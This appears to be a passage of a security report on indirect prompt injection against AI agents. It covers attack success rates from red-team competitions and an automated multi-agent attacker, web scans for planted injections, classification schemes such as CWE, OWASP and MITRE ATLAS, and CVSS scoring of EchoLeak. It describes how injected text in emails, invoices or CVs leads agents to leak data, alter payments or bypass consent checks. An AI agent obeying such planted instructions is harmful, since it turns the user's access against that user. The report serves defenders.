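Most of the models in these contests now have successors that resist old attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Google's October safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

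The Google DeepMind researchers doubted that this meant the problem was solved. They built an automated attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding. It had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, it found a working injection in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. It succeeded in 99 scenarios against each of three open-weight models (models anyone can download): Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

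These results depend heavily on the attacking model. Gemini 4 Argon also powered the strongest attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash, used as the attacker instead, never succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts. A vendor that tests its product only against a weak attacker could therefore report perfect resistance.

The attacker's goals in this test were deliberately harmless. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record a blood-pressure reading. This measures whether a model follows an outsider's instructions, separately from whether it detects harmful ones. A model that records the reading might still refuse to email a salary file, so the 34% figure does not estimate how often Argon would leak data.

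The main test also ran without Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test, the researchers attacked an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, through Google's cloud service with those defences on. They made 25 attempts at each of 80 scenarios and succeeded in six scenarios. The smaller test used different scenarios and a different attacker, so comparing the two results can't show how much protection the defences gave.

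| Test | Who measured | Attempts allowed | Defences outside the model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | Gray Swan and partners | No fixed number, 271,588 in total | Off | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 320 per scenario | Off | 34% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google DeepMind | 25 per scenario | On | 7.5% of scenarios |

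The last column mixes per-attempt and per-scenario percentages. A model that resists 99% of attempts may still fail in every scenario if the attacker can keep trying.

Success rates also vary with the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that generate compliance documents, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed 10.7% of them on average. It followed none of those that tried to override its task and 2% of those that tried to steal data, so it must have followed a considerably higher share of some other types. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk of data theft.

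Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer Gray Swan bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, which should better reflect the products people use. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as memory poisoning.

### The effect of repeated attempts

A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

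For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It gives these results for the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's competition, with 2% for comparison:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula's prediction was far off in the competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but Dziemian and colleagues report successes in only 13. Participants didn't spread their efforts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. If so, the average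 rate overstates the risk in the hard scenarios and understates it in the easy ones.

Repeated attempts with the same text are also not independent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had first succeeded, at least half worked again. A text that has worked once is therefore far more likely to work than a new one, and a text that has failed may keep failing.

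In an extreme case, 2% of malicious emails always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one malicious email to 100 employees with the same assistant then has a 2% chance of any success, not the 87% expected if each attempt were independent. But if the email does work, it works on all 100. A security team that tests one email repeatedly therefore learns very little about whether other emails would work.

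Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues measured this by letting their attacker save strategies that worked in one scenario and reuse them in later ones. Without this ability or any strategies to start from, the attacker failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 35% of scenarios, compared with 5% when it could save and reuse strategies.

Defenders can also lower the rate. An operator who notices the first ten emails can block the sender or remove a permission before the next 90 arrive. The calculation works best as a warning about small percentages. To make a forecast, a team would need to know how many different attacks it faces and how quickly it would notice them.

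### Evidence of malicious use

Google searched Common Crawl for real injection attacks and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finished loading.

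A small number of injections were meant to steal data. The example Google published appeared to be a website author's experiment. Other injections contained instructions for an AI assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine, but the researchers thought these were unlikely to work. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques from security research published in 2025.

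Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count for either month, so the rise could represent a few dozen pages or many thousands. The figure also measures only text found on pages, not whether any of it worked. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. That forecast is reasonable, but the 32% rise is weak evidence for it.

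Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's findings and similar work by the security company Forcepoint, described the web as slowly filling up with "traps" for AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in a million, and most were not attempts at theft, so the description is premature for the part of the web they could search. Their results broadly agree with Google's, but both teams searched Common Crawl for familiar phrases, so they would have missed many of the same attacks.

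Neither study identifies anyone who lost data or money. Chu says that two events confirm active exploitation of agents, but neither is good evidence that attackers are hijacking other people's assistants. In the first, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the spies used an AI agent as their own tool against their targets. The second, ShadowPrompt, is a vulnerability in Claude's browser extension, and a vulnerability shows only that an attack is possible.

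Almost all the successful attacks in earlier sections, such as EchoLeak, were demonstrations by researchers. They prove that the products were vulnerable, but not that criminals had found the same flaws.

The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack may leave few traces, as was the case with EchoLeak and the attack on Copilot's memory. A scan of the web can find injected instructions but can't show what an agent did after reading them. To confirm harm, an investigator would need the operator's records of what the agent read, which tools it called and where the data went.

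## How should a flaw be classified?

A company that finds a flaw like EchoLeak has to describe it to several groups of people. The programmers who repair it need to know which check was missing. The staff who monitor for intrusions need to know what an attack looks like, and customers want to know what they may have lost. Security teams can choose among several public schemes, which classify different things:

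| Scheme | What it classifies | A likely entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | The mistake in the product | Outside text in a model's prompt, followed by a server that fetched an attacker's address |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Broad risks, ranked for developers | Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure |
| MITRE ATLAS | What the attacker did | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration |
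| Effect on the victim | The harm | Loss of confidential data |

### Weakness types in the CWE

The CWE is the most detailed of these schemes. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, released version 5.0 on October 28, 2026, with 956 weaknesses, according to its *News & Events* (2026). Two of the CWE's entries deal with text going into and coming out of a language model.

The first is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which MITRE added in November 2024 as a type of command injection. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives".

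In MITRE's example, an application explains the difference between two CWE entries by inserting the user's two entry numbers into a fixed prompt. An attacker adds an instruction after the second number, and the model writes a pirate poem about a parrot. Restricting each input to "CWE-" followed by digits fixes the flaw.

That repair works because a valid entry number must follow a very strict format. An email assistant can't apply a similar rule to its users' mail. MITRE still rates cleaning up outside input as highly effective against the weakness in general. That rating seems too optimistic for a product that has to read ordinary prose.

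The definition also fits direct injection better than indirect injection. In EchoLeak, the employee asked an innocent question and the instructions came from a stranger's email, so the problem was not confusion between the user's input and the developer's instructions. In its advice on using the entry, MITRE allows that the root cause may be a different weakness if a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted.

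The second entry, MITRE's *CWE-1426*, covers products that don't adequately check a model's output. MITRE discourages assigning it to real vulnerabilities, partly because people often misinterpret it. MITRE describes prompt injection as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses" and directs analysts to established alternatives. For example, CWE-94 (code injection) applies when software runs the model's output as code, and CWE-116 applies when software should have made the output harmless before passing it on.

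MITRE compares many of these flaws to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores an attacker's text and later puts it into a database query. The text reaches the database indirectly, but the query is vulnerable for the same reason as in ordinary SQL injection. On this view, the model often gives attackers a new way to exploit a familiar weakness, which agrees with what Ma and colleagues found in open-source software.

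In April 2026 MITRE grouped 17 weaknesses into a view called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Four are specific to AI, including the two above, and 13 appear in many kinds of software. The general ones include missing authorisation (CWE-862) and execution with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), both of which would describe an assistant that can do more than its task requires. The view omits CWE-441, the catalogue's entry for the confused deputy, even though many security engineers understand these attacks as confused deputy problems. MITRE acknowledges that it "is still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses".

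An analyst can assign more than one entry to a flaw, because the CWE recognises chains, in which one weakness makes another reachable. One of MITRE's examples is a toolkit in which prompt injection (CWE-1427) let an attacker make the service fetch any web address (CWE-918, server-side request forgery). A similar chain would fit EchoLeak, but it still wouldn't record whose data the attacker could reach.

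Analysts should cite CWE entries by number because their names can change. MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 shows new names for several commonly used entries, including CWE-77 and CWE-94.

### Risk lists and attacker techniques

OWASP publishes its lists to help developers decide what to work on first. It released the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 4, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

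1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

These categories overlap because they describe different parts of an attack. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a harm, and excessive agency is a design fault in which a system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The salary-file attack involves all three, so classifying it under only one would leave out information that a developer needs.

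The ranking combines expert opinion with evidence from incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), says this edition is the first to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. He says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency, though Zenity sells protection for agents and so benefits from attention to that risk. The agreement is weaker for the top entry, prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first for the third time although relatively few recorded incidents involve it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Incident records probably understate the problem because these attacks can leave few traces, but nobody knows by how much.

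OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025 (covered in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, 2025). Its categories, which include goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, fit the attacks on Devin and on Copilot's memory better than the older list's do. But they still overlap, since a poisoned memory can hijack an agent's goal and lead it to misuse a tool.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, grouped by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or extracting data. Prompt injection is one of these techniques, and an attack usually combines several. The catalogue suits a monitoring team, which can write a detection rule for each technique. It is less useful to a programmer, because the same technique can exploit a missing approval step in one product and an unsafe database query in another.

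Lists of attacks also become outdated. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a guide to help Microsoft's teams triage AI security problems, and organised it by the type of attack on the model. Their list includes corrupting a model's training data, copying a model by querying it repeatedly, and recovering private data used in training. No entry describes an email from a stranger that directs an assistant with access to a user's files. The closest entry covers queries crafted to make a model perform a task its creator didn't intend, which they classify as abuse of the service.

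A classification by effect lasts longer, because the theft of a salary file is the same harm whatever technology the thief exploits. But it doesn't show what to repair, and the same weakness can have very different effects. MITRE calls the consequences of CWE-1427 "entirely contextual", and its examples range from offensive output to an attacker running code.

### Why "prompt injection" is a poor label

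Three published vulnerabilities show how little a reader learns from the term. Their descriptions come from two pages in a public vulnerability database, GCVE's *CWE-1427* and *CWE-1426*, and from GCVE's longer list of flaws filed under CWE-1427.

| Flaw | Product | What prompt injection made possible | CWE entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, a platform for software projects | Reading the contents of a private issue | CWE-1427 |
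| CVE-2026-18733 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents | Bypassing the consent check on a tool that runs shell commands | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2025-31363 | Mattermost, a workplace chat application | Extracting data from a server that the victim could reach | CWE-1426 |

The GitLab and Amazon flaws are both classified as CWE-1427, but the GitLab flaw exposed a private document, while the Amazon flaw undermined a control on running commands. The Mattermost flaw also leaked data, but it has a different CWE number, which MITRE discourages using. A team that searched for CWE-1427 to find leaks would miss the Mattermost flaw and turn up the Amazon one.

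Mattermost's summary is still useful because it identifies the missing control. The product didn't restrict which domains the model could request. A developer could start working on a fix from that description without knowing anything about the injected text.

Like Thacker's examples, these flaws show that "prompt injection" describes only how an attack is delivered, not the missing permission check, the exfiltration channel or the harm. A better description of the flaw in the salary-file attack would be "An outsider's email can make the assistant send any file the employee can open, to any address, without her approval." Each part of that sentence suggests a possible repair, such as limiting the files, limiting the addresses or requiring approval.

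### Nine ways in which injections differ

Even as a description of the attacker's entry method, "prompt injection" covers a wide range. Chang and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's Security Response Center, the University of New South Wales and ETH Zurich, published a taxonomy in November 2026 that divides indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions. Each has two values:

| Dimension | First value | Second value | Why the difference matters to a defender |
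|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted source | Trusted source | Limits on outside text won't restrict an insider's email |
| Fragmentation | Single-payload | Multi-payload | A filter that checks each input separately may miss a divided attack |
| Presentation visibility | Visible | Hidden | A person who reviews a web page won't see a comment in its code |
| Instruction interpretability | Directly interpretable | Transformation required | A model may understand a language or encoding that a reviewer doesn't |
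| Conditionality | Unconditional | Conditional | A test reveals nothing unless it meets the attacker's condition |
| Agent state modification | Non agent modifying | Agent modifying | Deleting the original text doesn't delete a rule saved in memory |
| Topic relation | Off-topic | On-topic | A false invoice total looks like the information the user wanted |
| Intended effect | Tool-selection manipulation | Content-only manipulation | A check on which tools an agent calls won't notice a changed account number |
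| Original-task completion | Task disrupting | Task preserving | A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent did nothing else |

The researchers included a dimension only if it captured something the others didn't and changing its value affected which defences would work. They don't claim the list is complete. They suggest that agents that process images or sound may need a dimension for the medium, and that groups of agents may need one for how an attack spreads.

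#### The user's task and the system

Earlier taxonomies mostly classified the attacker's text. Chang and colleagues classify that text together with the user's task and the system that receives it, because some of the labels depend on all three.

Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to pay a particular account. If the user asked only for a summary, the instruction adds a payment she didn't request, so it is tool-selection manipulation. If she asked the agent to pay the invoice, the instruction changes only where the money goes, so it is content-only manipulation. A rule that blocks unrequested payments would stop the first attack but not the second, although the attacker's text is identical.

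A flaw's classification also depends on the system. An email from a colleague counts as a trusted source only if the system's policy is to trust internal mail. An injection can't modify the agent's memory if the agent has none, so a team can rule out that value before testing.

Three of the labels (agent state modification, intended effect and task completion) record what the attacker intended. Labels based on results would change from one run to the next, so the researchers recommend reporting results separately.

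Some combinations of values are harder to defend against than either value alone. For example, a content-only attack that preserves the user's task leaves the sequence of tool calls unchanged and still gives the user what she asked for, so checks on the agent's actions and on its answer could both pass.

The labels aren't always easy to assign, because topics can be more or less related. The researchers had to adopt a convention that booking a hotel and booking a flight are different topics, though a travel company might reasonably treat them as one. Two teams should agree on such conventions before they compare their figures.

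#### Gaps in the benchmarks

The researchers used the taxonomy to examine nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test attacks. Most focused on attacks that were visible, unconditional, written in plain language, delivered in one piece and aimed at the current session. LLMail-Inject is large but has only four basic scenarios.

Nine dimensions with two values each allow 2^9, or 512, complete descriptions of an attack. That is too many to cover thoroughly, so the researchers looked at pairs of dimensions. There are 36 pairs with four combinations of values each, or 144 combinations in all. At least one benchmark covered each of 125 combinations, and none covered the other 19 (13.2%).

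Most of the gaps are combinations that pair two values from the table's third column. Of these 36 combinations, 15 (41.7%) were untested, compared with four of the other 108. A vendor could therefore test a product against all nine benchmarks without learning how it handles some unusual pairs.

The 13% figure doesn't measure how likely or dangerous the missing attacks are, and some may be rare in practice. It also overstates coverage, because one example is enough to count a pair as covered and the method leaves out combinations of three or more values.

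A small experiment suggests that the gaps can matter. The researchers took 40 test cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and had a model rewrite them to be conditional, on-topic and content-only. With no added defence, none of the 40 original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, but seven of the rewritten ones did (17.5%). Eight of the rewritten attacks succeeded against MELON, one of the defences tested.

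The researchers chose Luna partly because it had resisted every original attack, so its score could only get worse. Rewriting the attacks changed their wording as well as their categories, and either change could have caused the failures. The experiment shows that a system can pass every familiar test and still fail new ones, but not which dimension was responsible.

The taxonomy is useful for choosing tests and defences, but it doesn't fully describe a flaw because it doesn't record which control was missing, which permissions the attacker used or how data left the system. It also excludes instructions from the user, so it doesn't easily fit attacks like Reprompt, which places the attacker's text in the user's own request.

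### When a flaw receives a CVE

CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations authorised by the CVE Program, assign CVE numbers. A large vendor is usually the authority for its own products, so Microsoft decides whether a flaw in Copilot gets a CVE number.

The CVE programme's rules don't exclude a product because it uses AI or runs on the vendor's servers, but they leave the numbering authority considerable discretion. A CVE helps customers who install software find out which versions to replace. Customers of a hosted service often have nothing to install, so its vendor has less reason to publish one. A CVE is more likely if the flaw could have caused serious harm, or if customers need to act, for example by checking for poisoned memories.

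Microsoft assigned CVEs to EchoLeak and SearchLeak even though it fixed both on its own servers. Another vendor could fix a similar flaw without publishing anything, so the flaw would be missing from any count of CVEs.

Some flaws don't belong to a single product. In the GitHub attack, Invariant Labs found no fault in the connector's code, and the danger came from the permissions the user gave the agent. Other flaws are mistakes that individual companies make when they set up their own agents, as in the build scripts affected by PromptPwnd. These mistakes don't normally receive a CVE, even if they expose as much data as a flaw in a commercial product.

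Flaws that do have CVEs can be hard to count. GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the latest from August 2026. Ma and colleagues found more than twice as many model-dependent flaws, 41, in open-source components alone. MITRE created CWE-1427 late in the period they covered, and most of the 41 have older CWE numbers, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss them.

The records also don't reliably show whether a model had to act for the attack to work. About 900 of the 3,790 records that Ma and colleagues collected from three databases were duplicates, so adding the databases together would overstate the total by nearly a third.

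These problems can make the count too high or too low, but the omission of hosted services probably matters most for companies that buy AI assistants. A product with no CVEs may be secure, or its vendor may not publish them. A company using such a product should keep its own record of every flaw it learns about, including those without a CVE number.

### A classification record

The record below brings together the parts of a flaw that the existing schemes describe separately. It is a synthesis of those schemes and the cases discussed so far, not an established standard. Its eight fields describe EchoLeak and the Langroid flaw as follows:

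| Field | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Langroid (CVE-2025-46725) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry source | An outsider's email, which Copilot retrieved | Text that reaches the prompt, such as a question typed into a public chatbot |
| Model's role | Chose sensitive data and wrote it into an image's address | Wrote a malicious expression into a field meant for a calculation |
| Missing control | Separation of outside email from internal data, and a complete block on outgoing requests | A check that the field held only permitted calculations |
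| Authority used | The employee's access to her mail, files and chats | The permissions of the program running the agent |
| Channel or sink | An image request, passed on by a Teams service | `pandas.eval()` |
| Effect | Disclosure of data in the prompt | Code execution, and possibly control of the host computer |
| Persistence | No change to Copilot, but the email stayed in the mailbox and Copilot could retrieve it again | None required, though an attacker who can run code may install something lasting |
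| User action | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | None by anyone else if the attacker can use the chatbot directly |

Classifying both flaws as prompt injection loses most of this information. The Langroid record points to one line of code and one missing check. The EchoLeak record points to several controls, which different teams at Microsoft may have maintained. The authority field also shows who was at risk. EchoLeak exposed what one employee could read, while the Langroid flaw endangered the operator's server and potentially all its users.

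The team can derive the public labels from the record. For Langroid, the sink and the model's role point to CWE-94 or its narrower entry, CWE-95, which covers text that software passes to an evaluation function. CWE-95 is probably better, since MITRE's staff cite overly broad entries as a common mistake. For EchoLeak, the missing control and the channel suggest a chain of weaknesses, and the effect falls under sensitive information disclosure on OWASP's list.

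An outside researcher who reports a flaw will usually know the entry source, the user action and the effect, but may have to guess at the missing control. It is better to leave that field blank until an engineer has traced the path through the product, because a wrong guess could lead the company to repair a filter when the real fault is a permission.

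## How severe is a given flaw?

EchoLeak has two official CVSS scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue that adds its own analysis to published CVEs, gave it 7.5 (High). Both applied the same formula correctly but disagreed about two of its eight inputs. A company that sets repair deadlines by severity would set different deadlines for the two scores.

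Microsoft also grades AI flaws on its own simpler scale, based on what the attacker can do and whether the victim has to act for the attack to work.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft uses the following grades for prompt injection:

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
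| The same | Something, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the model's output | Either | None assigned |

The same grades apply to "input perturbation", in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces an incorrect output. The grades are guidelines, and Microsoft's staff also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

Microsoft does not assign severity ratings to reports of harmful content, such as a chatbot producing hate speech or false election information. It decides only whether each report is in scope for investigation.

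The table has changed since Microsoft introduced it in August 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability unless the text substantially changes what the model does. It excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker sees, but said the severity would be higher if other users saw the answer or if the answer fed into decisions that affected them. The current table has no grade for manipulated output, whoever sees it.

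This matters for systems that make judgements, such as the recruiting system that approves a candidate for an interview because of a hidden line in a CV. The candidate steals no data, so the flaw gets a severity rating only if that approval counts as a privileged action. There is a good case that it does, since applicants have no permission to approve themselves, but the table leaves this unclear.

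Microsoft has also changed its position on system prompts, the operator's standing instructions to a model. The 2023 version listed extracting them as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how sensitive they were. In the current table, extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". That is reasonable if developers assume that users can read the prompt. If a developer puts a password in the prompt, the mistake is storing it there, and the severity should depend on what the password gives access to.

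Some of the table's categories overlap. Making a model reveal another user's prompts counts as "input extraction", which rates Important at most. But those prompts are also the other user's data, and an injection that steals data without the victim's help rates Critical. A researcher who made a shared chatbot reveal another user's question could therefore cite either row.

#### Comparison with ordinary web flaws

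Microsoft has a separate table for ordinary online services, in which severity depends mainly on how sensitive the exposed data is. The most sensitive class includes payment data and customer data.

The two tables can give different grades to similar attacks. A cross-site request forgery that resets any user's password in an Azure service is Critical, even though the victim normally has to visit the attacker's page. A prompt injection with the same result would be only Important if the victim had to click a link. The AI table can also give the higher grade, because it rates a zero-click injection that exposes data as Critical regardless of how sensitive the data is. Microsoft's staff can adjust either grade, but a company that uses the AI table for its own products should probably add a question about the data's sensitivity.

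### EchoLeak's CVSS score

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and the formula turns them into a score. Microsoft's choices for EchoLeak appear in the CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces along with the NVD's. The record also gives them in an abbreviated form, called a vector, which starts with AV:N (attack vector: network) and lists the other seven values in the order of this table:

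| Metric | Microsoft's value | Number in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Selects the version of the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

Scope is "changed" when a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect something that a different security authority controls. The confidentiality, integrity and availability metrics record whether the attacker can read data, alter it or make the service unavailable.

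The calculation in CVSS 3.1, the version Microsoft used, has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of harm: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
2. Convert the result to an impact score. For a changed scope, this is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717.
3. Calculate how exploitable the flaw is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
4. Add the two scores and, for a changed scope, multiply by 1.08: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3. The maximum is 10.

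The NVD agreed with Microsoft on exploitability but marked the scope as unchanged and the integrity impact as None. For an unchanged scope, the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and the last step has no multiplier. The impact and exploitability scores add up to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

Neither organisation explains its choice of scope in the record, but both choices are defensible. Microsoft's makes sense if the attacker used a flaw in Copilot to reach mail and file stores that have their own access controls, and the NVD's makes sense if Copilot only disclosed data it already had permission to read.

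Microsoft has the better case on integrity, because the attacker's instructions added an image to Copilot's answer and suppressed the citations. This small effect helps push EchoLeak's score past 9.0, where the Critical band begins. The flaw would score 8.6 with a changed scope but no integrity impact, and 8.2 with the integrity impact but an unchanged scope. Microsoft's own severity scale, however, gives no weight to changes in the output.

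#### Two meanings of "Critical"

Microsoft's severity rating for a Copilot flaw can differ from the rating its CVSS score implies. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later information leak with the same vector as EchoLeak, a score of 9.3 and a Microsoft severity of Critical. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists a leak in Copilot's Business Chat that scored only 7.5, with the same values the NVD chose for EchoLeak. Microsoft also rated this leak Critical, which fits its own table, where zero-click data theft is defined as Critical. A customer who relied on CVSS would have classed it as High.

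A security team should therefore record which scale a label comes from. It should also keep the vector, because summaries can contain mistakes. For example, the STAR Labs entry for the Business Chat flaw gives the integrity impact as Low in one place and None in another, and only None produces a score of 7.5.

Microsoft's vectors also include three values that can change over time. For EchoLeak, Microsoft recorded that exploit code was unproven, an official fix existed and it had confirmed the flaw, which together lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. "Unproven" is an odd description because Aim Labs had demonstrated the attack to Microsoft, though it may mean only that no code was public. Teams should avoid comparing one flaw's adjusted score with another's base score.

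#### Severity and likelihood

CVE databases often show a flaw's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score beside its severity. This score is the estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. On November 16, 2026, EchoLeak's score was 7.2%, higher than the scores of about 94% of the flaws in the system. But Microsoft had finished repairing its servers a year and a half earlier, and no customer could still be running the vulnerable version.

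CVE-2025-59252, which has the same CVSS vector, had an estimate of 0.5%. Publicity around EchoLeak may explain some of the gap. Customers have no reason to act on either percentage when the vendor has already repaired the hosted service.

### Does asking a question count as user interaction?

Microsoft's 9.3 depends on treating EchoLeak as an attack that needs no user interaction, although nothing happened until an employee asked Copilot a question. If the analyst marks interaction as required, the number in the formula falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.2. The next table gives the results of changing that value, the attack complexity or both:

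| Assumption about EchoLeak | With Microsoft's other values | With the NVD's other values |
|---|---|---|
| No user interaction, low complexity | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |
| User interaction required | 8.2 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| High complexity | 7.5 (High) | 5.9 (Medium) |
| Both | 6.9 (Medium) | 5.3 (Medium) |

The wording of CVSS 3.1 favours counting the employee's question as user interaction. An analyst should mark interaction as required if anyone other than the attacker has to take part in the attack, and here the employee had to ask the question. Analysts commonly apply the rule this way to cross-site scripting, where the victim may only have to open a page she visits every day.

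The argument against counting the employee's question is that the attack's need for one did little to protect her. The attacker didn't have to persuade her to do anything unusual, and no security training would tell her to stop asking Copilot about the holiday policy. If thousands of people at a company use the assistant, somebody is likely to ask a suitable question before long. Counting the question puts EchoLeak in the same category as an attack that works only if the victim clicks a stranger's link.

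The 8.2 score follows CVSS 3.1 more closely, because the User Interaction metric depends on whether a person has to take part, not on how likely she is to do so. The objection applies to the metric itself, which has only two values.

CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, rates user interaction as none, passive or active. Passive interaction covers ordinary use of a product that happens to trigger an attack, while active interaction covers deliberate steps such as accepting a warning. Asking Copilot a question fits the passive value well.

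*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. In one attack, outside text influences what the agent prepares before anyone signs for the purchase. The researchers marked the user interaction as passive and gave the attack a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.3.

Some attacks need no user under any version. In PromptPwnd, a stranger's issue on GitHub could start an automated script that ran an agent, with no employee taking part. An attack on an email assistant that automatically summarised new mail every hour would also need no user. So a flaw can become more severe when a company changes an assistant from answering requests to running on a schedule.

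Microsoft's table, like CVSS 3.1, leaves unclear whether asking a question counts as user interaction. Its example of interaction is a click. A team that adopts the table should decide in advance how to treat an ordinary request, and write down exactly what the user must do for each attack to work. "The employee asks about annual leave" is more useful to the next reader than "zero-click" or "one-click".

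### Is an unreliable attack a complex one?

Prompt injections often fail, and analysts can disagree about whether that makes an attack's complexity high. The complexity rating affects the score more than the user interaction rating does. Rating complexity as high would lower Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5.

In CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success. It is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, so the attacker must put measurable effort into each target. The specification's examples of high complexity include repeating an attack until two operations in a program happen to overlap, and overcoming advanced exploit protections.

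Those examples, if read literally, would cover many prompt injections. An email that works on one attempt in 50 doesn't offer repeatable success, and EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a browser policy.

Repeating an injection may take almost no effort, since an attacker can send hundreds of different emails automatically. Once the EchoLeak researchers had found a way past Microsoft's filters, they could have reused it against other customers without repeating the work.

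CISA's entry in the EchoLeak record supports the view that the attack was easy to repeat. The agency answers a short set of questions about each flaw there rather than calculating a score. It recorded that attackers could automate EchoLeak and that nobody was known to have exploited it. It also described the technical impact as "total", which seems too strong for an attack that could take only what was in the prompt.

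A base score should stay the same over time, which is another reason not to derive complexity from a success rate. A model update can change the success rate even though the application still has the same missing permission check. An analyst who treats every drop in the rate as added complexity could change the score with each release.

A workable rule is to rate complexity as low when an attacker can easily repeat the attack, and high when the attack needs something they can't get by retrying. For example, complexity is high if an injection works only when the attacker knows the internal name of a secret project. Close monitoring may also raise complexity, because it can limit how many times an attacker can try before being noticed.

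EchoLeak probably deserves the low value under this rule, because its long email covered many common subjects and an outsider could send it to any number of employees. Aim Labs published no success rate, so the evidence is incomplete.

The metric can still give the same score to an attack that works 2% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. The report should state the success rate separately, along with the number of attempts, the number of different texts and the model version.

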